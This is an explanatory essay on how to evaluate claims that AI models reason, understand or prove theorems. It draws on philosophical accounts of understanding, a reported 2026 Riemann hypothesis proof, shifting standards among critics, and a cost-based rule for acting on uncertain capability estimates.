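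Asking whether a claim is about outcome, process or experience clears up much of the dispute over whether models "reason". Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 experiment in which strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought. In 2025, Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory found that replacing a model's correct reasoning text with wrong or irrelevant text didn't hurt its performance on a formal reasoning task. Both results count heavily against the claim that models reason if "reasoning" means following the written steps, but not if it means reaching sound conclusions. They are much weaker evidence about a process inside the network that the text doesn't describe.

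Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that it is more productive to discuss what models can do than why they can do it. Mitchell replied that to trust a model, people need it to give right answers for the right reasons, especially where nobody can check its answers. The researcher Tal Linzen wants a system that applies an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. Linzen's criterion is the most useful of the three because an evaluator can test for it without first settling what "reasoning" means.

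In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott suggested that programmers who had named part of a program "UNDERSTAND" rename it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. Critics can apply the same test to their claim that a model can't reason. If they replace "reason" with "G0034" and can no longer name anything the model will get wrong, their denial was only about whether the word "reason" applies.

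Evaluators sometimes have good reasons to change a standard. If a test turns out to contain a cue, the evaluator should replace the test, even after a model has passed it. The reason for the change should be one that would have applied before the pass, and the critic should say what the earlier pass still shows. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was the mathematical result people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Anyone who chose that sign and now dismisses it should explain why.

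Defenders of a claimed ability also shift their standards. Bubeck dismissed Apple's Tower of Hanoi results as a training quirk of obsolete models, and said that models from GPT-5.5 onward don't have it. He may be right, but his explanation, like any other excuse for a failure, is a hypothesis until someone reruns the puzzles on those newer models.

### When the definition decides

Suppose someone defines adding as something that nerve cells do. By that definition, a language model can't add, however many sums it gets right, because it runs on silicon chips. Millière and Rathkopf point out that when the definition of an ability includes its physical make-up, denying that a model has the ability becomes a matter of logic. Nobody needs to test a model to reach this conclusion, and the definition doesn't predict that the model will get any sums wrong.

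They recommend comparing people and models by the algorithms they use rather than what they are made of. Human abilities can guide the search but shouldn't be treated as requirements. This is good advice for arithmetic, where a sum is correct whatever produced it, but it is less neutral for pain. Someone who thinks pain depends on living tissue will object that ignoring the tissue assumes the answer. That person may be right, but needs an argument about pain, not just a definition.

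A definition can also guarantee a positive verdict. If "understands law" means passing the bar exam, then any model that passes understands law, and no later mistake in court can count as evidence against that claim.

### Understanding as an ability or an inner model

"Understand" causes more of these disputes than any other word. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) separate two main accounts of understanding. The ability-based account defines it as performing well across a suitable range of tasks, while the model-based account defines it as having the right internal representations or methods. Either account can add requirements about the system's history or subjective experience.

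They illustrate the difference with two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of real measurements and gets 83 percent of a test right. EQUATION calculates the distance as half the acceleration due to gravity times the square of the time. It ignores air resistance and gets only 76 percent right. A scientist who equates understanding with the test score will prefer LOOK-UP, while one who looks for the law inside the program will prefer EQUATION, even though both scientists agree on every fact about the two programs.

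The scientists disagree about whether the score *is* understanding or only evidence of it. But the ability-based account doesn't have to favor LOOK-UP. A wider test of ability can reverse the ranking by including times that aren't in LOOK-UP's table, where LOOK-UP fails and EQUATION succeeds.

| Account or added requirement | What someone would look for in a model that "understands multiplication" |
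|---|---|
| Ability | Right products for new numbers, and rejection of impossible answers |
| Inner model | A general method inside the network that produces the answers |
| History | A suitable connection between its training and real quantities |
| Experience | A conscious grasp of number, for which no accepted measure exists |

Both main accounts of understanding have weaknesses. On the account based on internal encoding, a person whose brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation would understand the law even if they regularly misapplied it, and few people would agree. On the ability-based account, an evaluator has to infer a wider ability from a limited number of answers.

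Chen and colleagues propose five steps for judging a claim that a system understands something:

1. Specify the system. It could be a type of network, one trained model, a model with tools, or a model and a person working together.
2. Specify what it supposedly understands.
3. Choose an account of understanding, with any added requirements.
4. Check that the evidence suits that account, and narrow the claim if the evidence covers less.
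5. State the conclusion.

They suggest that the choice between the accounts should depend on the purpose. Performance may be all that matters in a tool. Someone using a model to study human thought will care about its inner workings, and someone choosing an AI therapist may care about history and experience. But this flexibility lets either side pick whichever account suits the results, so the evaluator should complete the third step before testing.

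The framework also explains why the same exam score can justify different conclusions about a person and a model. GPT-4 scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam. A law graduate with that score usually also has legal experience and can handle unfamiliar cases. An evaluator can't assume the same of a model and has to test those things separately.

### What the Riemann dispute is about

The argument over the Riemann proof also depends on the meaning of a disputed word, "proof". In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (2026), De Toffoli and Duede say that a proof gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle they can check it themselves. For most of history, proving a theorem also required understanding the ideas that made it true, and mathematicians could share those ideas and build on them. A computer can check a formal proof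 without anyone understanding those ideas. De Toffoli and Duede suggest that mathematicians may therefore want a new ideal of proof. The article's introduction defines a proof as something shareable and intelligible that gives people insight, and the AI result doesn't meet that definition.

About a century ago, David Hilbert gave a rival definition of "proof", which Nesterov (2026) recounts in *Can AI truly prove anything?* Under this definition, a proof is a sequence of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier statements, A and "A implies B". Lean uses a different formal system but checks the same kind of thing, so the Riemann code is a proof in Hilbert's sense. No experiment on Claude could show which definition is right.

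In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to serve its purpose in mathematics. They reject the view, held by many philosophers, that an ordinary proof justifies a theorem because mathematicians could, with enough work, turn it into a formal one. In their view, logicians designed formal systems to capture arguments that mathematicians already found convincing, so the formal version can't be what made those arguments convincing.

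The requirement that people can check a proof doesn't clearly exclude the AI result. Someone who read its 17 million lines at ten seconds each, for 2,000 hours a year, would finish in about 24 years. Many of the lines call automated routines that hide further steps, so checking everything by hand would take longer. Even then, the reader might not see why the theorem is true. The case against calling it a proof therefore depends mostly on the requirement that a proof give insight.

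Requiring a proof to give insight also casts doubt on some human proofs. *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?* quotes the mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky on arguments that are "hardly ever checked in detail." It also quotes Peter Scholze, who noticed that, as far as he knew, every study group working through one of his theories had stopped short of a particular proof. De Toffoli and Duede could reply that Scholze understood his own proof and that other experts could too. That is fair, but it makes insight depend on the readers as well as the text. If mathematicians explain the Riemann argument in five years, the same code would become a proof even though it hadn't changed.

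The objection is much stronger when it concerns what mathematics is for. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis quotes William Thurston's view that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." The philosopher Yehuda Rav argued that an oracle that could rule on the truth of any mathematical statement would ruin mathematics, because people invent methods and concepts while they search for proofs. *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) adds that a second proof can be worth more than the first if it introduces a reusable technique or connects two fields.

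*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true." The mathematician Terence Tao wants the profession to put less weight on being first to a proof and more on explaining and improving it. These are good reasons to want more than the code. But "empty" still goes too far, because mathematicians have proved many theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and those theorems no longer need the assumption.

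De Toffoli and Duede open by saying that AI "is proving a lot of important mathematical conjectures," so they don't deny that it can find correct arguments. The Lean checks confirm that it can, at least when a mathematician guides it.

Explaining a proof is a separate ability. Alpöge published no readable version. Landymore reports that he first said the written argument ran to more than 250,000 pages, then called that figure a joke and said it was 60,000 pages, most of them probably unnecessary. This suggests that a readable account wasn't easy to produce, but it doesn't suggest that Claude couldn't write one. An evaluator could ask Claude for a 50-page explanation, give it to number theorists, and see whether they could answer questions about the argument or use its methods on another problem.

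### How each kind of objection can pass for the other

A critic who rejects an ability on principle can appear to be relying on failed tests. For example, a critic might say that a model can't reason because it fails at long addition. When the model learns long addition, the critic points to word problems, then to contest problems, then to open conjectures. If the critic is as sure after the model has passed all four kinds of problem as before it passed any, the conclusion was never based on the failures, even though each one was real.

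A critic can reasonably ask for new tests, since each may examine a different part of the claim. Before the next test, the evaluator can ask what the critic will accept if the model passes. A critic who relies on evidence will concede something, perhaps by limiting the denial to harder problems. If no result would change the critic's position, the critic should state the principle behind it.

Such a principle can also appear as an aside. Weatherall and Wolfson, summarizing Rav, write that "of course" theorem-proving programs are incapable of new ideas. Their argument about the value of proof doesn't depend on this remark. To defend it as a claim about ability, they would have to define a new idea and explain how to recognize one.

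The opposite mistake is to turn one test result into a general law. In February 2026, experts gave AI systems ten research problems and a week to solve them. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* opened by saying that the verdict seemed to be in and that AI was "not about to replace mathematicians," then added that it was too soon to be conclusive. Replacing mathematicians would take much more than solving set problems, so ten problems could hardly settle whether AI will replace them.

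In the second round, in June, the best model solved six of ten problems and did worse than top mathematicians, as Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*. That finding was sound for those models and problems, but the Riemann hypothesis was resolved five months later. Concluding from the test that models can never match top mathematicians would have required a separate argument about future models, because a test covers only models that already exist.

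Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, from earlier in 2026, shows how to word a denial. It stated that Claude had made progress on a related problem and that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week before. The denial covered one result at one time, so the later proof didn't make it foolish.

### A scale of verdicts

Most disputes need more than "can" and "can't". Four verdicts cover the common cases:

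| Verdict | When to give it | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Supported within a stated range | The model meets the standard on new problems, and cues and memory don't explain its success | Failures within the range under the same conditions |
| Explained by a cue or memory | Success disappears when the evaluator removes the cue or writes new problems | Success on problems without the cue or the remembered answers |
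| Unresolved | The results fit more than one explanation, or the sample is too small | A test on which the explanations disagree |
| Withheld on principle | The objection concerns a definition, a value or an experience that the tests don't measure | An argument, or a different definition |

"Explained by a cue or memory" means the success is no longer evidence of the ability, although the model may still have it. "Withheld on principle" can accompany any of the other three verdicts, as in Searle's view that computers calculate without understanding. A model can also receive different verdicts for different ranges of the same task.

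Suppose an evaluator tests an invented model, Abacus-1, on multiplication. Before testing, the evaluator sets a standard of 95 percent exact products, allows no calculator or code, and limits the working to 2,000 words. When the model falls short, the evaluator suspects the word limit is the cause and raises it to 8,000 words for the same problems. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 400.

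| Digits in each number | 2,000 words | 8,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 391 | Not tested |
| 8 | 262 | 374 |
| 10 | 44 | 52 |

The written verdict could read:

> We tested Abacus-1, version 1.3, on December 1, 2026, without a calculator or code. With up to 2,000 words of working, it multiplied random six-digit numbers correctly in 391 of 400 problems (98 percent, with a margin of error from 96 to 99). This supports the claim that it meets the 95 percent standard at six digits. Memorization is an implausible explanation, because there are about 800 billion such pairs. When we suggested a wrong answer in each of 400 further problems, it still got 388 right. At eight digits, it did not meet the standard with 2,000 words. With 8,000 words, it got 94 percent right, with a margin of error from 91 to 96, so whether it meets the standard under that limit is unresolved. At ten digits, it fell far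 short under both limits, and the word limit does not explain the failure. We did not test people or examine the model's internal method, and we take no position on whether it consciously understands what numbers are. We would withdraw the first finding if the model made 30 or more errors on 400 new six-digit problems under the same conditions.

The verdict uses "multiplied" because that is what the tests measured. Claiming that the model "understands multiplication" would require at least the further checks in the Princeton framework. The version number matters too, since the next update could extend or shrink the range.

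### Which mistake costs more

An evaluator can credit a model with an ability it lacks or deny one it has, and the two errors rarely do equal harm. The first misleads people who rely on the model. Chen and colleagues give the example of an AI psychiatrist that can prescribe medication. If its benchmark scores reflect memorized cases, a patient with unusual symptoms could get the wrong drug. When an evaluator wrongly denies a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks, the people deciding whether to release the model and how closely to guard it are misled.

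A simple calculation shows how the same evidence can justify different decisions. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the ability, *C* the cost of wrongly crediting it, and *D* the cost of wrongly denying it. Acting as if the model has the ability is the cheaper choice, on average, when

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *D*)

If an accountant loses nine times as much by trusting a model that multiplies badly as by needlessly checking one that multiplies well, the accountant should rely on a model only when the chance that it multiplies well is above 90 percent. If missing a dangerous ability does 99 times as much harm as taking unnecessary precautions, a safety team should take precautions whenever the chance that a model has the ability is above 1 percent. If failed tests leave a 15 percent chance that a model has the ability in question, the accountant shouldn't rely on it, but the safety team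 should still take precautions.

These consequences should affect the decision but not the estimate of *p*. A safety team that reports a 15 percent chance as "the model can do this" will mislead people, just as it would by reporting "it can't", and will struggle to get anyone to believe its next warning.

Yudkowsky compares the Riemann proof to a private company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium. The uranium isn't weapons-grade, but the process that made it might be able to enrich it further. He argues that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. The proof makes that more plausible, because a long argument in number theory is hard to produce by luck. But improving AI also involves choosing experiments and waiting for expensive training runs, so a safety team needs direct tests of that work.

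An objection on principle offers no protection against a harmful ability. A program that breaks into a hospital's network does the same damage whether or not the model that wrote it understood networks. For safety decisions, the claim to test is that the model can get into the network with the tools and human help an attacker could have.
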